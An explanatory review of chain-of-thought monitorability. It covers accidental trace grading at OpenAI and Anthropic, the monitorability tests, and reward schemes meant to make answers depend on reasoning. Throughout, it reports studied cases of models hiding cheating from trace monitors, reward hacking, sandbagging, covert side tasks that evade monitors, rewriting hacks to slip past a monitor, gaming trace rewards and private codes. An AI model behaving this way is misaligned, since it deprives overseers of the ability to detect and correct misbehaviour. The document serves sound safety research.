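Showing the grader the trace makes no difference when the grader only compares a number with an answer key. But a language model grader may take the trace into account even if it isn't told to. Suppose a model is filling in a spreadsheet, can't find the sales figure for March, and makes one up. A grader that sees only the spreadsheet will give about the same score whether or not the trace admits this. A grader that also sees the trace will probably lower the score for admitting it, which unintentionally creates the same incentive to leave out admissions as Baker and colleagues'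 penalty did.

Such a leak is hard to notice because the model's scores still rise, and the only symptom may be that certain sentences stop appearing in its traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* speculates that the cause was partly organisational, because many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, any team could make the mistake, and no one was responsible for checking all the environments.

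Redwood argues that someone could have caught Anthropic's largest leak by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes leak, 100 random examples have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one leak (1 − 0.92^100). If only 0.01% leak, the chance is about 1%. The reader also has to know that traces shouldn't be in what graders receive. An automatic check that alters only the trace and tests whether the reward changes would work better for rare leaks.

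### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI discovered its leak when it ran a new system for detecting graded traces on past training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's account before publication, says the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It is unclear whether that is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of one part.

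OpenAI tested whether the traces had influenced the grader by comparing the grader's scores with and without access to the traces. The two sets of scores agreed about as often as those from two graders that couldn't see the traces and had slightly different prompts. So any influence was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt.

OpenAI also measured the models' monitorability over the affected stages of training and found it fairly constant. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected. A rerun is the best evidence of this kind because it shows what the model would have been like without the accidental grading. OpenAI did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

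Finally, OpenAI described experiments in which various amounts of reinforcement learning with graded traces did not change several properties of the traces. All but one of these experiments applied the grading to more samples than the training of any affected released model did.

### What the monitorability score measures

The score comes from a set of tests that OpenAI researchers introduced in "Monitoring Monitorability". They later released much of the set publicly, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. There are three types of test, and in each a monitor has to work out something about a model's behaviour.

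Intervention tests change a problem, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell when the change affected what the model did. Process tests check whether the trace reveals how the model solved a problem, using questions with only a few known routes to the answer. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can detect a property of the result. One such test uses coding tasks that are impossible to complete.

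The metric, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. The intervention tests use a modified version, since some of the behaviour would have occurred without the intervention. If a hint raises the rate of some behaviour from 20% to 50%, the hint accounts for only three fifths of the cases where the behaviour occurs, and it would be unfair to expect the monitor to attribute the rest to the hint.

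A trace can fail these tests because it omits the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. But it doesn't have to record everything to pass. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the trace.

The suite has already produced one false alarm about reinforcement learning. During a large training run, the score on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) appeared to fall. The researchers had sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept every problem where the behaviour was more common with it. But a model that gets a question wrong 30% of the time in both conditions might produce 11 wrong answers in one set and 8 in the other. The test would then count this chance difference as sandbagging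 and lower the monitor's score for missing it.

Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. Using the same samples for both would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect. With this correction, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. The apparent drop was therefore not evidence of obfuscation, but the results don't show that monitorability was preserved either, because the model had almost stopped sandbagging on these problems and the monitor had little left to detect.

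### What OpenAI's tests could miss

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer had considered the affected models riskier to deploy after learning that graders had seen the traces, but OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of that added concern. That evidence made a large, easily measured effect unlikely, though the reviewer still worried about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

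Suppose that in 0.1% of the attempts scored by the affected grader, the model's trace mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, and the grader lowers the reward. Training might then teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. With the grader scoring 1.5% of attempts, this penalty would occur in 15 attempts per million. (The review's figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication error.) The comparison of graders would miss something so rare. The monitorability score could also stay constant, because the model would still write openly about hints, mathematics and impossible coding tasks.

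OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought it was unlikely that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying content, but they couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer agreed, putting the chance at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the traces would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. But developers would lose an early sign that the model had such goals, and later models that learn from its outputs might inherit the problem.

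The reviewer also considers a grader that responds to the trace only slightly, but across many kinds of episode. If two graders that can't see the trace disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changes the verdict 1% of the time. The reviewer guesses that training might have used ten trillion tokens in total. One per cent of the affected 1.5% would then be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

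That comparison assumes that the effect of training pressure grows in proportion to its size, so a weak influence on many samples has the same effect as a strong one on few. The reviewer says little research has tested this. The assumption could also be too optimistic for developers who use GRPO, because its normalisation can magnify a tiny preference about the trace just as it magnifies a small format bonus.

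OpenAI's pressure experiments are a reasonable answer to the worry about scale, since most applied more pressure than the released models received. Redwood's reviewer found them compelling for the properties they measured. But they didn't measure rare admissions, and a model may learn to leave those out faster or more slowly than it learns, say, to sound more confident.

How reassuring this is also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company shared its draft, answered the reviewer's most important questions and edited its post in response. The reviewer says the scale of the training is commercially sensitive, which explains why OpenAI left it out. But the reviewer calls the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects the company of choosing only favourable evidence.

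### Anthropic's larger leak

In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error gave reward code access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are learned scorers, so the content of the traces could have affected the scores.

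The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's review of the OpenAI incident applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic reported it only for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. It gave two reasons for thinking that any such ability was limited.

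The company had replaced Mythos Preview's traces on mathematics problems with paraphrases, and the model did just as well. This makes it unlikely that the model was using a private code on those problems. But the test can't reveal a plan to cheat that a trace leaves out, because the paraphrase will leave it out too.

Anthropic argues more generally that Mythos Preview should be less capable of complicated plans that it keeps out of its trace, because it does much better at complex software and mathematics tasks with written reasoning. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that complicated cheats may be hard to carry out without writing about them. Anthropic acknowledges that this reliance on written reasoning protects less against simple misbehaviour, such as subtle sandbagging, which may need little reasoning.

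Anthropic also says that reading traces does not reliably detect harmful intentions in any leading model, so its risk assessment didn't depend much on them. Redwood accepts this as a partial defence. It did not think the incidents were typical of how carefully Anthropic handles the parts of its safety plan that matter more to it.

But Redwood pointed out that this was at least the second technical error of its kind. An earlier one had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Before that, graders had seen the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to prevent it. Redwood estimated that it would have taken a few hours to notice the larger leak when it first happened, and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments.

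It thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors and cited OpenAI as the company that seemed to have avoided them. OpenAI later disclosed errors of its own, which suggests that a company with no reported errors may just not have looked closely enough yet.

### The leak returns

By June, technical errors had again exposed traces to grading in "a small fraction of episodes", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model.

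In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reviewed the company's safety failures. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the report's new estimates of how many training episodes had leaked traces. The estimates are lower bounds, and the report says that the company more than once believed it had removed almost all the leaks, then found others.

The table lists these estimates alongside the chance that 100 random episodes would include a leak. The last column shows how often three of the models obeyed instructions about their own traces, such as avoiding a certain word, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic published the test results in its June system card.

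| Model | Episodes with leaked traces | Chance of a leak among 100 episodes | Trace instructions obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 64% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the original 8%, perhaps because the new estimates count only leaked episodes that Anthropic then trained on. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, new controls are meant to bring leaks below 0.1%. At that rate, someone would have to read about 3,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of finding a leak, so manual spot checks would no longer be enough.

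Outside scrutiny of these estimates has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, which evaluates AI models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't compare its claims with training records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

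### Did the leak make Claude harder to monitor?

In AISI's test, the models with more leaked episodes had more control over their traces, as would happen if grading had taught them to manage what they write. But the comparison includes only three models, and the two with the most control are also the most capable. Reinforcement learning might have produced the same pattern without a leak.

A model that can keep a word out of its trace when told to might never hide anything on its own initiative. The test results also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Anthropic ran its own version, Mythos 5 followed the instructions much more successfully with a prompt that AISI had tuned than with the standard prompt. With the tuned prompt, Mythos 5 had more control over its trace than Opus 4.8 and about as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that monitorability has declined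 since the recent Opus models.

Anthropic also ran OpenAI's process tests, and Mythos 5 revealed how it reached the answer about as often as other Claude models did. Anthropic skipped the intervention tests because the interventions had changed recent Claude models' behaviour too little to give informative scores.

AISI also had the models carry out a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Mythos 5 was better at doing this undetected than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, and often needed no written reasoning for either task. Against a weak monitor given only its actions, Mythos 5 completed the side task more than 60% of the time, and the monitor detected the side task little better than chance. A stronger monitor did substantially better but still missed some cases.

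On Anthropic's tests of this kind, Mythos 5 was less capable of covert work than Mythos Preview. In one, SHADE-Arena, an optimised prompt raised Mythos 5's rate of undetected success from almost zero to 9.2% by making it mention the side task less often in its trace. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it was harder to monitor than the recent Opus models, but judged it similar to Mythos Preview or slightly easier to monitor. Anthropic thinks the disagreement comes mostly from differences in the tasks and monitors, which seems likely.

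In commentary on the August report, thezvi goes further and writes that Anthropic believes the leak substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in its SHADE-Arena results, although the company saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. This is a paraphrase, so the original may be more cautious. If it is accurate, Anthropic has detected damage from accidental grading.

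Even so, a model's score can't show how much of the damage the leak caused. Measuring that would require a second model trained the same way but without the leak, like OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that the accidents were not the main reason Claude's traces seem to reveal less than those of OpenAI's models. On this view, Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its output, so ordinary training on outputs also shapes its traces.

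### What the developers' policies cover

According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI aims to keep testing how monitorable its models' traces are and to follow its own advice against strong pressure on them, though that wording leaves some room for weaker pressure. The company has promised to publish these test results for future reasoning models for as long as monitoring traces remains an important part of its safety strategy. It already uses monitors that read traces to catch reward hacking and other misbehaviour, including by agents working inside OpenAI.

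Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read traces or internal activations, with two exceptions. One is the accidental leak. The other exception is that filters with access to traces selected some of the older models' transcripts that newer models learned to imitate. This could have a similar effect to grading, because if a filter removes transcripts with worrying traces, the new model sees fewer examples of a model saying worrying things.

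The company also keeps the monitors that watch for misbehaviour during training separate from the reward. When a monitor finds a problem, Anthropic tries to fix the cause, such as a faulty environment, instead of penalising the flagged behaviour. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview records of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught and asked it to rewrite them to be less noticeable. After a single attempt, the monitor still detected every hack often enough to treat it as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 edits, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers such repeated attempts unrealistic because it doesn't train against the monitor, but they would become more realistic if the monitor accidentally affected the reward.

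But grading policies can't cover everything that affects traces. Redwood's reviewer thinks companies and activists would be making a mistake if they focused too much on preventing trace grading, since imitation of older models' outputs and spillover from rewards on outputs may well matter more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports part of this concern. It found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its trace, while better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without a trace. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that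 make monitoring possible were already weakening in the models it tests before release.

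## Can a reward make the answer depend on the reasoning?

Developers can also use the tests that cut or alter a trace to set rewards. They can reward the model more when its answer would have been different without the trace, instead of rewarding tags or well-rated steps. This is closer to what developers want, but it is still a process reward, and a model may find unintended ways to raise it.

### Paying for causal importance or sufficiency

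Yu and colleagues tried adding each of their two measures to the outcome reward:

R = R_outcome + β × causal importance

R = R_outcome + α × sufficiency

To save computation, they forced an answer at ten evenly spaced points in each trace instead of after every token. Measuring sufficiency requires calls to a second model, so in those runs they sampled four responses per question instead of eight. A weight of 1 worked best for both measures.

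Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both measures, and accuracy ended up about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with causal importance, at a weight of 0.8, also matched that accuracy, though they improved more slowly at first. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with sufficiency. Sufficiency also rose on a stricter version of the measure, so the model wasn't just copying the question into its trace.

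A judge model also found more concrete steps and explicit calculations in the traces, but some of those calculations are nonsense. One task is to find how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with causal importance, the model wrote out two lists of apparently arbitrary three-digit numbers and concluded, "The answer is: 557."

That trace would score very well, because nothing before the last line points to 557. The divergence is close to 1 at the first nine points and 0 at the tenth, so it averages about 0.9. With a weight of 1, this response earns nearly as much reward as a correct answer with an idle trace. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, only causal importance separates the responses, and the update favours the trace whose answer stayed unpredictable longest. Counting the bonus only for correct answers, as Fan and colleagues did with their reasoning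 scorer, would remove this incentive.

Sufficiency has a different loophole, because the formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer. In one trace from the sufficiency run, the model calculates the hexadecimal number 0x45befea53 and then answers −0xa. A verifier that followed the calculation could reach 0x45befea53 both times, and the trace would get a full score even though the model's answer doesn't follow from the reasoning.

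Neither reward reliably helped on tasks the model could almost never solve. The rewards encourage the model to use its trace but contain no information about how to do the task.

### Showing the model how to reason first

Worked examples do contain that information, which may explain why imitating o3-mini's traces before reinforcement learning helped so much on the eight low-scoring tasks. Yu and colleagues had asked o3-mini to explain each solution as if teaching a student. Even two or eight traces raised causal importance to between about 0.18 and 0.28 and sufficiency to between 0.45 and 0.5. A few examples also helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

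Unlike the added rewards, this method doesn't grade the traces during reinforcement learning, so the model has no trace score to game. With the larger sets of examples, it also improved accuracy, which the added rewards didn't do.

The drawback is that someone has to supply good traces. That is easy when training a small model on puzzles that o3-mini can solve, but a developer training the strongest available model has no better model to copy. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't seem to be a substitute. Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO on five tasks, and the traces were as uninformative as before.

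### Filtering out text after the answer is settled

*Drop the Act* takes a different approach, called ProFIL. It trains a probe on the starting model's activations to recognise performative steps, meaning those after the first correct forced answer.

During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the starting model processes each new response, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If the average score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the response's reward and advantage are set to zero.

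Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the probe flags two of those four. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With the filter, only two responses earn a reward, so their advantages rise to +1.73, the wrong ones get −0.58, and the flagged pair gets 0. The filter therefore reinforces the other correct responses more strongly without punishing the flagged ones. A flagged wrong response also gets 0, so padding could protect it from the usual penalty.

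The table compares ProFIL with ordinary GRPO on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The flagged share is the percentage of traces with a probe score of at least 0.9, except on the tool-use task, where it is the average percentage of planning blocks.

| Task | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
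| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The paper summarises these results as a reduction of 11–100%, but the 100% is a fall from three traces to none out of 500, and the MMLU-Redux figure is a fall from eight to four. Only the LiveCodeBench result, a fall from about 35 traces to 10 out of 131, is clearly large. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by about four problems at the end of training. The paper's main table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. Both accuracy differences are weak evidence because each condition had only one training run.

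By contrast, a length penalty produced the shortest LiveCodeBench traces but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, presumably because the model cut useful reasoning along with the filler, or instead of it.

Outside judges agreed on the direction of the change but not its size. GPT-4.1, which didn't see the probe's scores, rated 49% of the LiveCodeBench traces as faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. (An abstract of *Drop the Act* on a conference website lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for the same 24-point gain.) But when a judge compared pairs of traces, it rated the one from ordinary training as more padded only 57% of the time, not far above chance.

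### Does the probe stay valid?

A policy trained against a probe on its own activations might learn to change those activations while keeping the behaviour. ProFIL prevents this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model. But the score then depends only on the prompt and the text, so a policy might fool the probe with different wording, as it might any fixed scorer of text. The probe also estimates when the starting model would have settled on an answer, and the trained model may settle sooner.

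The researchers checked for both problems on LiveCodeBench. They labelled new traces using forced answers at several stages of training, and the original probe separated performative traces from the others perfectly each time. A new probe trained on the updated policy measured a fall from 29.0% to 6.9%, close to the original probe's figures. This is good evidence that the original probe stayed reliable during this run, though a longer run might still expose a weakness.

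Headings such as "Approach" or "Explanation", which often introduce a restatement of a finished solution, appeared in 72% of the high-scoring traces after ordinary training and in none after ProFIL. If the probe partly relies on headings, a policy could lower its score by repeating itself without them. The fresh labels suggest that this didn't happen here.

ProFIL saves reading time and tokens by removing reasoning that comes too late to affect the answer, but even a perfect filter wouldn't make the answer depend on the reasoning that remains. A model that can compute 17 × 6 before it starts writing could satisfy the filter by writing less, and the shorter trace would still be unnecessary.

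### Rewarding steps that rest on evidence

When a question comes with documents, a program or judge can check whether each reasoning step uses the right ones. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. A verifier checked each step against the evidence needed for the answer, and the result changed how strongly the training update affected that step.

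Suppose a correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and the discount factor is 0.2. Supported steps get the full +1.73, while unsupported ones get +0.35. In a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, unsupported steps get the full −0.58 and supported ones get −0.12. Whether a step is judged supported affects only the size of its credit, not the sign. This is safer than adding a separate reward for good steps, because a wrong answer never gets positive credit for citing the right documents.

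Gui and colleagues also changed the outcome reward to discourage guessing. If the starting model gets a fraction x of questions right and a fraction y wrong, the reward is y for a correct response, −x for a wrong answer, and 0 for declining an answerable question. Attempting such a question then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above x / (x + y). This threshold is two thirds for a model that starts with 60% right and 30% wrong, and one third for a model that starts with 30% right and 60% wrong, so a weak model has more reason to try.

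Averaged over three benchmarks, FaithRL lowered the rate of wrong answers by 4.7 percentage points and raised the rate of correct ones by 1.6 points compared with earlier RLVR methods. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% on the kind of task used in training and by 6.5% on other kinds. A step counts as supported if the evidence backs it, even if the model didn't need that step to reach its answer. A model that remembers the answer could therefore still cite the right documents without relying on them. Using FaithRL also requires knowing in advance which evidence is needed.

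In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) reward similar connections in models that use a search engine. Their method, VERITAS, checks whether each search follows from the model's reasoning, whether the next piece of reasoning uses what the search found, and whether the final reasoning supports the answer.

Their tests of existing models included two versions of a model called Search-R1 that were about equally accurate on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but had very different traces. One version got 48.0% of answers exactly right, and its final reasoning contained its answer 80.8% of the time. The other, which appears from its label to have had an added format reward, got 48.8% right, but its final reasoning contained the answer only 3.2% of the time. This is one pair of models, so the format reward may not be the cause.

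Training with VERITAS improved the use of search results by about 14% and the support for final answers by about 7.7% over a comparable Search-R1 model, and accuracy also rose. The learned scorer that judges whether reasoning uses the search results is likely the weak point. It approved 33.9% of the reasoning from the version labelled as having a format reward, while a stronger judge approved 24.1%. That was the largest gap among the six models tested on this benchmark, and a model being trained could learn to exploit it. A model could also pass the final check by writing its answer in its reasoning just before giving it.

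### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, designed a reward to keep traces informative even while another part of the reward penalises what they say. It uses the other responses in a GRPO group for comparison:

score = log(probability of the answer after its own trace) − log(average probability of that answer after each trace in the group)

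The result is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the trace reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt does. The researchers divide it by the answer's length, scale it, cap it and add it to the reward.

Suppose eight of 16 traces lead to one answer and eight to another, and that, given any trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to that trace's answer and 0.05 to the other. Before scaling, every response scores log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64. If all 16 traces lead to the same answer, every score is 0, even if the model needed each trace to reach it. If 15 traces lead to one answer and one leads to the other, the response with the unusual answer scores 2.19 and the rest score 0.06. The cap limits this bonus for giving an unusual answer.

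The experiments used three tasks with loopholes. In one, a program had to pass two visible tests, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard mathematics problem. In the third, a formal version of a theorem only had to compile. The researchers made cheating more likely by training the model on examples of it in the programming task and by hinting at the loophole in the mathematics prompt.

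When the reward also penalised traces that a monitor flagged, the models learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning, much as in Baker and colleagues' experiment. With the mutual-information term added, cheating disappeared in programming, never emerged in mathematics, and fell substantially in the theorem task. The monitor's accuracy also stayed higher, but this is weaker evidence because a monitor that labels every trace "genuine" is always right if the model never cheats. A judge's ratings of how complete the programming traces were are better evidence, at 2.60 out of 4 with the term and 1.67 without it.

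The obvious way to game this reward is to write the answer in the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B on science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. When they told the model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55.1% did, and the mutual-information estimate rose by about a quarter. They conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, partly because a judge found explicit attempts in only about 1% of traces. But a model can game a reward without its trace containing an explicit attempt, and the increase in copying seems to be a reason for concern.

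Because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, there is also a danger that the model will write its reasoning in a private code. In a test on simple equations, the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for getting the right answer while convincing a monitor that it would get the wrong one. One of five runs with the mutual-information term produced traces the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest mutual information, though the model got most of the equations wrong. In three of the other runs, the model wrote mistakes into its trace and partly ignored them when answering. Using a different model's probabilities would discourage codes, but the researchers haven't tested this.

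### Rewards that backfired or did nothing

Zhao and colleagues trained vision models whose answers increasingly disagreed with their traces. Adding a reward for agreement fixed this. But when the researchers also trained on questions with misleading captions, to make the models more robust, training tended to collapse onto shortcuts and the gain in robustness was limited. A reward for agreement could allow this, because a model that repeats a caption's claim in both its trace and its answer is consistent even if it ignores the picture.

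Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy had even less success with their small video models. Besides rewarding well-placed boxes, they tried rewarding steps that were necessary for the answer, rewarding steps in the right order, and giving each step its own credit. Over two or three training runs, none of these changed accuracy or citation quality by more than the normal variation between runs. With so few runs, they could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

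Before reinforcement learning, they had also tried to build in dependence directly. For half the training examples, they changed one intermediate answer in the trace to a wrong one and penalised the model for still giving the correct final answer. The penalty was

−0.2 × log(1 − probability of the correct answer)

so a model that was 90% sure of the correct answer despite the error lost 0.46, and one that was 50% sure lost 0.14. This penalises a model for noticing a mistake and recovering from it, which is often exactly what we want a model to do. A model could also learn to recognise altered traces and answer them differently, without relying on intact ones.

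Writing traces also lowered accuracy. On CLEVRER, a model trained on a mix of two datasets to cite evidence judged 73.9% of answer options correctly, compared with 90.6% for a model trained on the same questions without traces. A reward that makes a model rely on its trace is of little use if the model answers more accurately without a trace.

### The case for leaving traces ungraded

A simpler policy is never to let a trace affect the reward. This removes the direct incentive to leave out an admission, which matters most for behaviour that the developer hasn't thought to test. The policy is also easier to audit, because a program can check whether any grader receives a trace, while deciding whether a particular trace reward is harmless takes a long experiment.

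The main drawback of the policy is that developers lose a way to repair traces that are already uninformative. The policy also doesn't guarantee that good traces stay good. In the mathematics and theorem tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward depended only on the result. One model trained without the mutual-information term reached 1/2 in its reasoning about a melting snowball problem, then answered −50 to use the loophole.

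In another version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues argue that avoiding pressure on traces may therefore not be enough, and that developers should add a training stage for monitorability. The stage they tested combines the mutual-information reward with a penalty for changing the model's answers too much. When applied to a model that had learned to cheat and hide it, the stage raised the monitor's accuracy to about 79%, the same as before reinforcement learning. In another test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to conceal product defects from customers after training on documents about company policy and monitoring. The extra stage cut outright denials from 75.7% to zero, and the model then disclosed every defect.

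These recoveries are impressive, but the method can have side effects. When the researchers applied it to Qwen3-32B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 34.2% to between 5% and 12%, although refusal was not part of the reward. The model also wrote that it might be in a test less often with one setting and more often with two others. These changes may be welcome, but they were not intended. The stage can also make traces longer. A version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to be concise wrote a median of 256 tokens, and recovering most of the lost detail raised the median to 598.

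If a model is going to cheat, saying so in its trace makes its answer easier to predict, so the mutual-information reward encourages it to disclose the cheating, whereas a penalty on the trace's content encourages it to keep quiet. Not every method that rewards dependence has this effect. Once the correct answer is available, ProFIL treats any further text as padding. If a model writes code that passes the tests and then admits that it special-cased them, the admission could cause the filter to discard the response.

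Training a model to score high on causal importance makes a high score less informative, just as training against a monitor makes a low score from that monitor less informative. A developer should therefore keep at least one test of whether the answer depends on the reasoning out of training, and separately check whether traces reveal cheating the developer already knows about.

Training a model to imitate a few good traces and then using an outcome reward looks like the safest of these options for developers who rely on reading traces to catch misbehaviour. This method doesn't grade traces during reinforcement learning, and it produced large gains in both causal importance and sufficiency. But imitation still shapes what a model writes, and neither measure shows whether a model that learned from tidy worked solutions would also write down a plan to cheat.
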